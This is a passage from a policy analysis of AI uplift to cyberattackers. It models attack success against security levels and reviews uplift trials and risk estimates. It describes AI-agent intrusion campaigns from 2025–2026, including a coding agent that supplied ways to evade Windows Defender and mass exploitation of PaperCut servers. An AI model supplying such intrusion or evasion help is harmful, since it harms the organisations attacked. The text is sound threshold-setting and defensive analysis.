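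The points are conventions. Common Criteria describes them as "not mathematically proven" and says they may need adjusting for different technologies. Evaluators have adjusted them for smartcards and similar devices. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), they score the discovery of a flaw separately from its exploitation, then add the two. Separate scores would help with AI, since a model might be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, or the reverse. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, still uses the method in *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025).

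Detection can also affect the result. An evaluator can rule out an attack that needs two weeks if regular patrols would catch the intruder sooner. Common Criteria does not extend this reasoning to products that attackers can reach over a network, which matter most for AI. The total also measures the effort behind a successful attack, not the probability that a particular attacker will succeed.

### From pairs to a grid

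RAND pairs each attacker category with the security level meant to stop it. Real attackers also go after targets with higher or lower security, so a threshold needs to cover the other combinations too. The grid below lists attacker categories down the side and security levels across the top, and each cell gives the chance that one operation succeeds without AI. The percentages are invented and assume that the goal is to copy a protected file within the time and budget of each category.

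| | SL1 | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10% | 2% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| OC2 | 50% | 15% | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| OC3 | 85% | 55% | 15% | 3% | under 1% |
| OC4 | 98% | 90% | 60% | 20% | 4% |
| OC5 | 99% | 98% | 90% | 65% | 35% |

In this grid, an OC2 attacker has a 15% chance against an SL2 target. If an AI model raises that to 55%, the attacker has in effect moved down a row, and one capable person with $10,000 can do what formerly took ten professionals and up to $1 million. Against SL3, the same model might raise the OC2 attacker's chance only from 2% to 4%, far short of the 15% that an OC3 team has. An evaluator therefore has to measure uplift separately for each security level.

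A model also cannot supply some of what separates the rows. OC3 includes insiders, whose main advantage is the access their employer gave them, so a claim that a model turns OC2 attackers into OC3 attackers makes sense only for OC3's outside team of ten. OC4 and OC5 include legal cover from a state and the ability to intercept communications.

Filling in the real numbers would be difficult. RAND's definitions imply that the cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right should be below half, as should those above it, where weaker attackers face the same defences. The definitions don't limit the ten cells below the diagonal, such as an OC4 operation against an SL2 company. RAND's feasibility scores come closest to filling a column, because the experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company at SL1. But the experts rated single steps towards a theft, not the whole theft,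 and considered whether the attacker would be willing to take each step, so a score of 4 out of 5 for bribery can't be turned into an 80% chance of stealing the weights.

Each cell also covers only one operation. An attacker with a 4% chance of success who made 25 independent attempts would have a chance of about 64% (1 − 0.96²⁵) of succeeding at least once. Attempts on the same target are rarely independent, since a defender who notices one may fix the weakness it targeted, but whoever sets a threshold still has to specify how many attempts it allows.

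The grid needs a column to the left of SL1 for weakly defended targets. SL1 already includes a second login factor, backups and fairly frequent updates, so it roughly describes a baseline-protected target. Actively defended targets fit somewhere around SL2 and SL3. Isolated targets don't fit neatly at any level, because SL5 requires isolation but also everything in the four lower levels.

### Objections to the grid

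A sceptic could say that the grid is circular. If SL3 means "stops OC3", then an OC3 attacker has a low chance against SL3 by definition, and no test could show otherwise. This would also hide the effect of AI. If AI models made criminal groups much stronger, a company that those groups could now break into would be classed as never having been at SL3, or as no longer at it, and the number in the cell would stay low.

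Defining each column by its list of controls solves this problem. The number in each cell is then a prediction that can turn out to be wrong, and a rise in it measures uplift. RAND's lists make this possible because they name specific measures, such as two independent layers of security at SL3. The lists need a date because attackers' abilities change. Nevo, who led RAND's study, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. In 2009, Bodeau and colleagues cautioned that their assignment of techniques to levels was only a snapshot, and that less skilled attackers might soon have methods then limited to advanced ones.

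The levels are also only ranks, so arithmetic with them is meaningless. The budget limit rises by $9,000 from OC1 to OC2 and by $990 million from OC4 to OC5, yet each is a rise of one level. The seven numbers in the IEC example average about 2.3, which hides the zone's score of 1 for response, the part that matters most against an attacker who has already stolen a password. RAND likewise warns of its own scale that stronger protection against one kind of attack doesn't compensate for gaps elsewhere.

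This objection rules out phrases like "an uplift of 1.5 levels", but it doesn't affect the probabilities in the cells. An evaluator can still subtract 15% from 55%, or average the probabilities across a group of targets, weighted by the number of each kind. The evaluator needs the levels only to find the right row and column.

A harder problem is that a company can have every control on a list and still be easy to break into. It may have bought a monitoring system that nobody looks at, or protected every login except one. RAND says that its lists are not a compliance regime. IEC 62443 addresses the problem by distinguishing three kinds of level. According to ISAGCA, the target level is the one a plant's owner wants, the capability level is the one its products can provide if configured properly, and the achieved level is the one assessors measure once the plant is running. The standards separately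 rate how reliably people follow security procedures. Only the achieved level is relevant to AI thresholds, because an attacker faces the system as it is.

Measuring that level is harder than defining it. In June 2025, ISAGCA still listed the parts of the standards on conformance metrics and on rating security programmes as unreleased. Red teams, experts an organisation hires to attack it, provide more direct evidence. RAND requires an elite external team at SL3, and Common Criteria has evaluators carry out attacks when they need to confirm a theoretical score. But a failed attack shows only that one team didn't get through with the time and tools it had.

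RAND's scale is also harder to apply outside AI companies. Model weights are very large files that few people need to copy, so limiting how fast data can leave the building is a strong defence. The same limit would protect a hospital less, because hundreds of staff need patient records at all hours and a criminal seeking a ransom can encrypt the records without taking any out. SL5 also puts security ahead of keeping systems available, which could be dangerous on a ward.

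The best way to apply these scales to a different asset is to keep the attacker categories and rewrite the controls. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did this for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. An employee can give those away in a conversation, so they added six methods of attack, including drawing information out of staff and looking over their shoulders, and emphasized limiting what each person knows more than before. They note that a company might reasonably choose security level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights, so one company needs more than one rating.

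A version for hospitals would start from a different attacker goal, such as stopping treatment for several days, and give more weight to restoring systems quickly. Cyber Prep's higher levels, which depend on whether an organisation can keep working with an intruder inside, would be a better model than SL4 or SL5. The hospital version would also need its own percentages, because the chance of stealing weights from an SL3 company does not indicate the chance of shutting down a hospital.

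## Why the same AI help has different effects on different targets

In the invented grid of attackers and security levels, an AI model raised a lone professional's chance of success by 40 percentage points against one kind of target and by 2 points against a better-defended kind. Such gaps can arise because AI can make the attacker more skilled, make each attempt cheaper, or cut the number of steps at which a defender might notice the intruder. Each of these effects matters more for some targets than for others. The short formulas below describe them, using illustrative numbers unless a source is named.

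### Skill against hardness

A common way to model a contest between ability and difficulty is an S-shaped curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s + u − h)))

Here p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, s is the attacker's skill without AI, u is the uplift from the model, and h is the target's hardness for the attacker's goal. The last three share one arbitrary scale. When skill plus uplift equals hardness, each attempt has an even chance of succeeding. The table shows an attacker with a skill of 2 and a model that adds 2.

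| Target | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Gain in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (h = 0) | 88% | 98% | 10 | 1.1 |
| Moderate (h = 3) | 27% | 73% | 46 | 2.7 |
| Hard (h = 8) | 0.25% | 1.8% | 1.6 | 7.3 |

The model gives the same help in every row, multiplying the attacker's odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e², or about 7.4. The attacker would nearly always have succeeded against the easy target anyway, so better odds change little. The chance of success against the hard target is still below 2% after the increase. The chance rises most where hardness equals s + u/2, which is 3 here. A novice with a skill of 0 would gain most from the same model at a hardness of 1, so which targets a model endangers most depends on who uses it.

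A threshold based on the gain would prioritize moderate targets, while one based on the ratio would prioritize hard ones. The gain is the better guide to harm, because the expected extra harm is the number of attempts times the gain times the harm per success. Over 1,000 attempts, this model adds about 462 successful attacks on moderate targets and 16 on hard ones. For the total added harm to be equal, a success against a hard target would have to do about 30 times as much harm. That is quite possible if the hard target is a national payment system and the moderate one is a chain of shops, so a threshold should weight the gain by the harm per success.

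The ratio is still useful when someone knows how many attacks of a certain kind succeed each year but not how many fail. Multiplying that number by the ratio gives the new total if the number of attempts stays the same. The ratio can also give early warning, since it is already large when the gain is small. But it can mislead on its own, because a rise in the probability of success from one in a million to one in 100,000 is tenfold and may not matter. Evaluators who report the probability both with and without the model let readers calculate either measure.

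Small gains per attempt also add up when attackers can keep trying. Over 100 independent attempts at the hard target, AI help raises the chance of at least one success from 22% to 84%.

### The number of attempts

If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, an attacker with a budget of B can expect pB/c successes. Suppose AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $1,000 to $50. A budget of $100,000 then buys 2,000 attempts instead of 100. With no change in skill, the attacker can expect about 538 successes instead of 27 against moderate targets, and about 5 instead of 0.25 against hard ones.

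Costs may not fall that far for the most capable models, which CyberScoop reports can be exponentially more expensive to run. An attacker may therefore have to choose between many attempts with a cheap model and a few with a more capable one.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, explains that criminals who want money need their average gain from an attack, counting the failures, to exceed its cost. In a scalable attack, such as mass phishing, doubling the number of victims adds very little cost. In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets, because each victim takes work, such as finding out where someone went to school in order to answer a security question. Scalable attacks reach almost everyone, but only a few types of attack are scalable, and defenders soon notice them. Non-scalable attacks may succeed more often, but the attacker has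 to find victims who are worth the effort.

Finding those victims is hard when they are rare. Suppose a share v of all targets is worth attacking, and the attacker needs a share T of attacks to pay off. The attacker must find a visible feature that is at least T/v times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. In Herley's example, one target in 10,000 is worthwhile and the attacker needs one success in 20, so the feature has to be 500 times as common. An attacker who pays $1,000 per attempt and earns $20,000 per success needs that success rate to break even. If each attempt costs $50, one success in 400 is enough, and the feature only has to be 25 times as common.

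Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), uses this reasoning to explain why so many people neglect security and come to no harm. An attacker who spends effort on each victim has to choose victims of above-average value and ignore everyone else. The same probably applies to small firms. A neglected server that was easy to break into may have survived for years because nobody thought it worth an afternoon's work. Cheap AI labour removes that protection without changing the server's hardness.

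AI may help less with the last stage of the crime, turning access into money. Herley notes that banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves with stolen passwords have to recruit people to accept the money and send it on by other means. The supply of recruits limits the thieves more than the supply of passwords does.

Extra attempts are also less useful against a single target. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that today's automated attacks mostly repeat one technique, so against any given target they tend to all fail or all succeed. AI could produce attempts that differ from one another. If an attacker has to get past k defences, each of which fails with probability q, then the chance of at least one breach in N independent attempts is:

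L = 1 − (1 − q^k)^N

With q at 0.2, the fall in cost from $1,000 to $50 has these effects:

| Defences on the route | 100 attempts | 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 3% | 47% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.5% |

The moderately defended target again suffers the largest loss. If its owner added two more defences, the chance of a breach in 2,000 attempts would fall to 2.5%, slightly below the original figure. Lohn finds more generally that the number of attempts an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of defences, so a few good defences can offset a very large increase in attacks.

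That result assumes that an attacker learns nothing from failure. Lohn also considers an attacker who never has to beat the same defence twice. This attacker needs only about k(1 − q)/q attempts, which is 20 for the target with five defences, compared with 3,125 on average for an attacker who starts afresh each time. Each defence only delays an attacker who learns, and the defender has to notice the attack during that delay.

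### Staying undetected

If a defender has a chance d of noticing an intruder at each step, the intruder's chance of finishing n steps unseen is (1 − d)^n. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. If a model found a route with half as many steps, the chance of finishing unseen would rise from (1 − d)^32 to (1 − d)^16.

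| Chance of detection at each step | Unseen after 32 steps | Unseen after 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 19% | 44% |
| 20% | 0.08% | 2.8% |

The shorter route doesn't change an intruder's chance of staying unseen when nobody is monitoring the target. It raises that chance by 25 percentage points under light monitoring. Under good monitoring, it makes the intruder about 35 times as likely to stay unseen, but the chance is still below 3%.

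A model could also make an intruder easier to detect. If it halved the number of steps but raised the chance of detection at each step from 20% to 40%, the intruder would finish undetected only 0.03% of the time, less often than without the model's help.

Attacking faster has a similar effect to taking a shorter route. In another of Lohn's formulas, the chance that a single attack succeeds is e^(−λτk), where λ is the rate at which the defender detects intruders and τ is the time taken to beat each of the k defences. If AI makes both sides ten times as fast, each attack has the same chance of success, but a faster attacker can make more attempts. Lohn doubts that attackers can speed everything up, because people still take time to open a phishing email, the network limits how fast files can leave, and intruders often go slowly to avoid setting off alerts.

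Lohn gives an example, encouraging for defenders, in which attackers learn but can also be detected. A target has 15 defences, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each attempt. Even 100,000 separate attackers would together have less than a 5% chance of a single breach. However, few organisations are likely to have 15 independent defences on every route. An attacker who gets in through a forgotten server with access to the right files can face only one or two.

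### RAND's trial with 157 people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give an AI model to some people but not others and compare their results. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call this a human uplift study. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one that RAND ran for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Its 157 participants, who were novices and people with technical backgrounds, attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks leading to a complete break-in. Half, chosen at random, could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

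On the easiest chain, access to AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. The S-shaped curve would produce this pattern if the easiest chain was moderately hard for novices and the others were far too hard for everyone. This is weak evidence for the curve, though, because the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant.

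A trial of this size could also miss a large ratio on hard targets. If 78 people in each group had attempted the hard target in the first table, on average 0.2 would have succeeded without AI and 1.4 with it. In about a quarter of such trials, nobody in the AI group would succeed, even though AI had made each person seven times as likely to do so.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on. Half of the people with AI access had a request refused by a model, so the trial measured the effect of models with safeguards in place. Attackers who get round the safeguards might gain more.

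Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge. In the trial, human participants with a chatbot and eight hours had failed at the harder challenges. The targets were the same, so the difference came from better models and from letting an agent do the work. A conclusion from the trial that AI was little use to novices against such targets would have been wrong within months. Nobody was defending the targets in either study, so the results don't show whether the attacks would have been detected. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that future tests need active defenders.

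RAND's trial hinted that novices gain more from AI, but a larger contest suggested that experienced teams do. In NeuroGrid, which the training company Hack The Box ran over three days, 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams tackled 36 challenges at four levels of difficulty. The AI teams completed significantly more challenges, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. The organisers did not assign AI at random, so the teams that used it may have differed in other ways. Still, the result fits Jackson and colleagues' point that an expert can correct a model's mistakes. If experts do gain more, u depends on s, and the formula wrongly treats them as separate.

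### Estimates for nine kinds of attack

Nobody can run a trial in which spies break into a real arms manufacturer. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, therefore used estimates. They built nine risk models, each for one category of attacker on RAND's scale, one type of target and one method. Expected yearly harm in each is the number of attackers, times attempts per attacker, times the chance of success, times the damage per success. For ransomware attacks on firms with 75–250 employees, the figures without AI are:

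10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

To estimate the effect of AI, they tied these factors to two benchmarks, Cybench (a set of security puzzles) and BountyBench (which uses real flaws from programmes that pay for reports of them). They considered a "state of the art" AI from late 2025 and a future one that could do all the benchmark tasks. Nine human experts estimated how each would affect attacks on small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts and used its estimates.

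With the AI of late 2025, expected harm increased in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was for phishing by amateurs, partly because models can gather information about individuals and write them personalized messages. This fits Herley's account, since AI would make a non-scalable attack scalable.

Murray and colleagues included two pairs of scenarios to test whether AI would help attackers move up to larger, better-defended targets. For ransomware, they found no clear sign of this. AI increased the number of groups attacking small firms and the number of successful attacks on them. It had little effect on the number of groups attacking large firms, and successful attacks on those firms rose only modestly. When states sabotaged electricity utilities, the number of attackers rose more for a large utility with 7–9 million customers than for a smaller one with about 500,000, but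 the number of successful attacks rose less.

These pairs are only a rough test of hardness, because a target's size also changes the reward. The ransomware groups hoped for about $1 million from a large firm and $100,000 from a small one. With the AI of late 2025, total expected harm fell for both ransomware against large firms and top-level espionage. Murray and colleagues attribute this to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to get in the way of skilled attackers and often gave narrower ranges that left out extreme losses. The drop in expected harm therefore does not show that AI makes large firms safer.

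The estimates also suggest a much smaller increase in volume than the twentyfold one in the cost example. For attacks on small firms, the simulated experts' most likely figure was about 215 attempts per group per year with the AI of late 2025 and 250 with the future AI, compared with 200 without AI. Attempts per attacker were not the main source of change in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts cited the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure as limits on volume. Some human experts thought AI could save ransomware groups a great deal of technical work, but others doubted that the groups would want to attack so much more often. They also pointed out that newcomers need more than technical skill, since one ransomware operation, LockBit, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

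The human and simulated experts disagreed most about volume. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts often gave lower estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, by up to 70%. Partly as a result, the human experts expected a much larger rise in total harm, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

A computer worm is an almost perfectly scalable attack because it spreads from machine to machine by itself. The few experts surveyed in GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* expected yearly damage to rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, if AI able to create such worms became widely available. They were very uncertain about these estimates.

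These figures deserve little weight. In the small-firm scenario, the simulated experts' 90% range for yearly harm with late-2025 AI runs from about $9 million to $1.7 billion, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. The estimates also don't independently test the formulas, because an expert who believes that AI helps most against moderately defended targets will give numbers that reflect that belief.

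Insurance claims provide some evidence from real attacks. Chubb's *2026 EMEA Cyber Claims Report* found a sharp rise in the number and cost of claims from small and medium-sized firms in Europe and the UK, while the frequency of claims from larger businesses was at a five-year low. This pattern is consistent with the ransomware estimates for small and large firms, but the claims don't show that AI was the cause, and they cover only insured firms.

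### Where the formulas fail

An attacker must get through every stage of an attack, and may be more skilled at some stages than at others. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of passing each of three stages and a 10% chance of passing the fourth, which gives about a 7% chance overall. An AI model that made the first three stages certain would raise this only to 10%, while one that raised the fourth to 50% would raise it to 36%. How much AI helps therefore depends on whether it helps with the stage that the target's defences make hardest. In the invented grid, if the model's uplift had been the same at both security levels, the professional's chance against the harder target would have risen from 2% to about 12%. It rose only to 4%, which implies that the model helped less with the obstacles there.

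Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that, between them, they had used its models for all 14 types of tactic in a standard catalogue of attacks. This shows that attackers use AI at every stage, but it doesn't show how much each use improved their chances of success.

Uplift also depends on the tools and computing power around the model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the American contractor Booz Allen in which Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th out of 18 models. With software that connected it to hacking tools and kept it on task, it rivalled the winner. Anthropic likewise finds that higher-risk attackers are most durably distinguished by the software they build to link the stages of an attack. More computing power can also help people who lack the skill to build such software.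 In UK AISI's tests, giving a model ten times as many tokens (the units of text it processes) improved its results by up to 59% without any expertise from the user.

Hardness is difficult to reduce to one number as well. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, measures a task's difficulty by how long an expert takes to do it. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had an even chance of completing tasks that take experts about three hours. An even chance is the point on the S-shaped curve where skill equals hardness, so expert hours could provide a real scale for h. But expert hours leave out the chance that a defender will interrupt the task.

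The formulas also treat the target as given, but most attackers choose theirs. Suppose the attacker in the first table can earn $10,000 from an easy target or $20,000 from a moderate one. Without AI, the easy target is worth about $8,800 per attempt on average and the moderate one $5,400, so the attacker picks the easy one. With AI, the averages are $9,800 and $14,600, so the attacker switches. AI has improved the attacker's chances against both targets, yet the attacker's success rate falls from 88% to 73%, so a falling success rate doesn't necessarily mean that AI has made an attacker less capable.

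AI's effect on the hardest targets is also difficult to forecast because attackers choose their targets. Past attacks on the hardest ones came mostly from people who thought they had a chance. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. If no such hackers have ever tried, the number of attempts without AI is zero, and multiplying it by any ratio still gives zero. An evaluator would have to estimate directly how many would try once they had the model, and how often they would succeed.

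## Attacks on many weakly defended targets as a threshold

Because attackers can choose easy targets, a developer could base a threshold on how many weakly defended organisations a model lets one attacker break into, rather than on whether the model can defeat a well-defended target. To take invented numbers, a model might cross the threshold if a novice with $5,000 could use it to take over the networks of 100 such organisations in a month, even if none of those networks was monitored.

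Irregular's *Offense at Scale* comes close to this proposal but sets no threshold. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, holds that most organisations rely on "attacker scarcity", meaning there are too few skilled intruders to bother with them. It argues that if AI makes the difficult parts of an attack easy, what matters is how many targets attackers can pursue. Manheim, in *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI*, likewise expects automated attacks on targets that are "secure-by-apathy".

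Some published thresholds already partly cover attacks on many weakly defended targets. OpenAI's definition of its High level begins with removing "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", although one of its two examples requires reasonably hardened targets. Meta's earlier framework had a third cyber threshold, for widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud, where the damage is the total of losses across many victims. Total harm also depends on both the number of attackers and how much each can do, and the Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question how to define uplift spread across many novices, as opposed to uplift that helps one attacker do something very large.

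### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

The extortion campaign against 17 organisations is an early example. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) dates it to July 2025, so Jackson and colleagues' date of "early 2025" looks too early. The victims included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code broke in, helped decide which data to steal, and analysed the victims' finances to set the ransoms, which started at $75,000.

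Jackson and colleagues describe the attacker as having limited technical skill, but Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated. The attacker also gave Claude a file of preferred methods, which a complete beginner could hardly have written unaided. Anthropic says little about the victims' defences, but it does report that Claude supplied other techniques for hiding malware from Windows Defender when the first attempts failed. Windows Defender is the antivirus program that comes with Windows, so getting past it doesn't show that the victims were well defended.

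Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a much broader campaign. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. These devices control traffic between a network and the internet. The attacker got in through administration pages that the owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login factor, and did not exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves.

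AWS rates the attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker used AI services from at least two companies to write tools, plan attacks and generate commands. At several organisations, the attacker then copied the entire database of staff logins and tried to reach the backups, which often precedes a ransom demand.

This attacker mostly failed against better-defended networks. The attacker's notes, left on an exposed server, record repeated failures against patched services and closed ports, and describe one victim's most important systems as "well-protected". AWS found that the attacker moved on to softer targets and struggled to adapt when the AI's plan didn't fit the target network. The figure of 600 counts devices, and some organisations owned several, so there were fewer than 600 victims.

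A later attacker used a newly disclosed flaw against many organisations. PaperCut, which makes software for managing printers, published a security advisory on 27 August 2026. GreyNoise (2026), a company that studies attackers through a network of sensors, found that a probably Russian-speaking attacker began using AI to develop an exploit on 31 August and broke into the first real victim just under four hours later. The next morning, hundreds of agents running a DeepSeek model inside OpenAI's Codex software began the main attack. They broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By 2 September, they had compromised at least 440 PaperCut servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers were in education.

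Most of these break-ins were shallow. The agents harvested credentials from 280 of the 440 servers, but gained administrator rights over the whole network at only 12 organisations. They might have gained those rights at more, because the attacker had not followed up on every victim when GreyNoise last looked. At one site, a protective filter run by the internet company Cloudflare stopped them.

The PaperCut victims had left a server reachable from the internet and unpatched for about five days. The median time to fix a flaw that attackers were exploiting was 43 days in Verizon's data, so not all of the victims were neglectful. A campaign this fast can catch organisations that have baseline protections and patch at an ordinary or even a good pace.

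In October 2026, Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge used an exposed copy of Cairn, a free platform for running AI agents, to watch another attacker. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that this Chinese-speaking criminal wrote fewer than 100 characters of instructions and left the agents to attack e-commerce websites. In about three weeks, the agents tried more than 1,200 sites and broke into sites belonging to over 100 companies, using both DeepSeek and Claude Code. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours.

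Some of those companies were large, but the agents did not necessarily reach anything important. The appliance maker SharkNinja said that the agents had entered a standalone site with only product support information. Deere, which makes farm equipment, had no indication that the agents had reached sensitive data. Not all the targets were easy, though. One attack on a big company impressed Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades. The agents found no weakness in the company's main application, so they searched for related systems, discovered a control panel and spent hours exploiting a subtle flaw in it.

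Other cases from 2026 are smaller. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a beginner breached 14 companies while AI agents did nearly all the work. Claims Journal also cites two cases from the Israeli firm Gambit Security. In one, extortionists used the coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations. In the other, attackers with an AI agent breached 25 companies and stole at least 600,000 credit card records.

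The tools are now widely available. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that ARTEX, an open-source attack platform released in July, lets people with minimal expertise attack many targets at once. Some of these users gained privileged access in under three hours. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) counted about 4,200 exposed copies of such platforms on 23 November, though security teams also use them to test their own systems. Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026) reports that CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents involving such platforms at government agencies and critical infrastructure organisations, but has not given a number.

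### Measuring volume

The most direct measure is the number of compromises per operator per week. The table gives rough averages for four of these campaigns, treating each as the work of one operator.

| Campaign | Compromises | Period | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, 2025 | At least 17 organisations | About a month | 4 |
| FortiGate firewalls, 2026 | Over 600 devices | 39 days | About 110 |
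| PaperCut servers, 2026 | 395 organisations | About two days | 395 in one week |
| E-commerce sites, 2026 | Over 100 companies | About three weeks | About 33 |

These rates count compromises of firewalls, product support sites and whole networks, which are not equally valuable. If only control of a whole network counted, the PaperCut figure would fall from 395 to 12. Attacks through suppliers are also hard to count. The FBI describes an ARTEX attack on customers of a cloud backup service that exposed more than 2,250 organisations further down the supply chain. An evaluator could count that as one compromise or as thousands. A threshold would need to specify the attacker's goal, what counts as one compromise, and the period. The period should be several months, since an attacker can't expect a new flaw like PaperCut's every week.

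Counting per operator makes sense as long as people limit the number of attacks, which they still do to some extent. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which covers a later FBI notice, reports that people still pick the targets and supervise the agents.

Another candidate threshold is the cost per compromise. Fagerland estimated that the campaign against e-commerce sites used about $5,000 worth of AI processing, or $50 per success. With 1,200 attempts, that is about $4 per attempt (c in the earlier volume formula) and a success rate of 8% (p). The cost per compromise is c/p, so it falls if a model becomes cheaper or more capable. Evaluators should report both c and p, because a cheap model that only ever beats the weakest 8% of sites poses a different danger from one that beats more of them each month. The $50 estimate leaves out the criminal's time, the servers and the cost of turning access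 into money.

The time from a patch's release to mass exploitation would show how long defenders have to react, but the usual statistics don't measure it. Suzu Labs' *Mean Time to Exploit Has Gone Negative. Security Strategy Has to Change* (2026) reports that Mandiant's average time to exploitation fell from 63 days after the patch in 2018 to below zero in 2024, and that the latest figure is seven days before the patch. This average measures when exploitation starts, even if the attacker is a spy agency with a single victim. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* instead measures the time until CISA lists a flaw as exploited. The median has fallen from 8.5 days to 5, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. A single victim can be enough for a listing too, and the figures also depend on how quickly CISA updates its list.

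A better measure would be the time until an attacker has compromised, say, 100 organisations through the same flaw. For PaperCut, that was about five days after the advisory. The attacker did not work on PaperCut for most of that time, and went from an empty workspace to the mass attack in less than 18 hours. Someone who started as soon as the advisory came out could plausibly have begun the mass attack within a day, before most careful organisations had installed the patch.

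### Whether the losses add up

Supporters of a volume threshold can argue that many moderate losses add up to a severe one. Murray and colleagues estimate that a successful ransomware attack on a small firm causes about $0.8 million of damage. At that rate, 125,000 successful attacks would cause $100 billion, which approaches the "hundreds of billions" that OpenAI counts as severe. An operator who repeated the PaperCut campaign every week would break into about 20,000 organisations a year. If every break-in led to a ransomware attack, about six such operators could do that much damage. If only the 12 networks a week that each operator fully controlled were attacked with ransomware, it would take about 200 operators. Neither scenario is realistic, because suitable flaws are too rare and criminals would struggle to negotiate so many ransoms. But the difference between 6 and 200 operators shows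 that how deeply each network is compromised matters as much as the number of victims.

Losses could also grow faster than the number of victims. A single school that loses its systems can call in specialists and borrow equipment from neighbouring schools, but if 200 schools lose theirs in the same week, they have to compete for the same specialists and their neighbours have nothing to lend.

WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading attacks from 2017, show how much damage mass compromise could do before AI. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries, two months after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. A White House estimate put NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion, and the Frontier Model Forum names it as a precedent for catastrophic cyberattacks. Much of the harm came from NotPetya's automatic spread between organisations that nobody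 had individually chosen to attack.

Sceptics can cite the same figure, since even NotPetya did no more than a tenth of the damage required by OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Nobody has shown that any of the recent AI campaigns came near NotPetya, and Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the agents took from the 100 companies. The supply of weak targets is also limited. Two criminals who break into the same neglected server don't do twice the damage, and a wave of attacks prompts other owners to patch. An attacker with access to 395 networks still has to make money from them, which Herley identified as a bottleneck long before these AI campaigns.

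The sceptics are probably right about the campaigns so far, but a threshold has to give warning before the harm becomes severe. Thresholds tied to hard targets may give that warning too late for mass attacks. According to Irregular, the first model OpenAI classified as High for cyber capability was GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, and it did so as a precaution. By then, a criminal had used a competitor's coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations. If models improve at attacking weak targets first, as the S-shaped curve suggests, the number of victims could rise for a long time before any model defeats a hardened network.

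The American think tank CNAS (2025) gives another reason to expect defenders to fall behind. The most capable models may be too expensive for defenders to run across all their systems, while attackers can afford to target one part. Attackers who target many sites have less of this advantage because they pay for every site they try. But $5,000 for 1,200 sites is a small obstacle, and most victims of such campaigns have no AI defences.

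### Whether AI makes the difference

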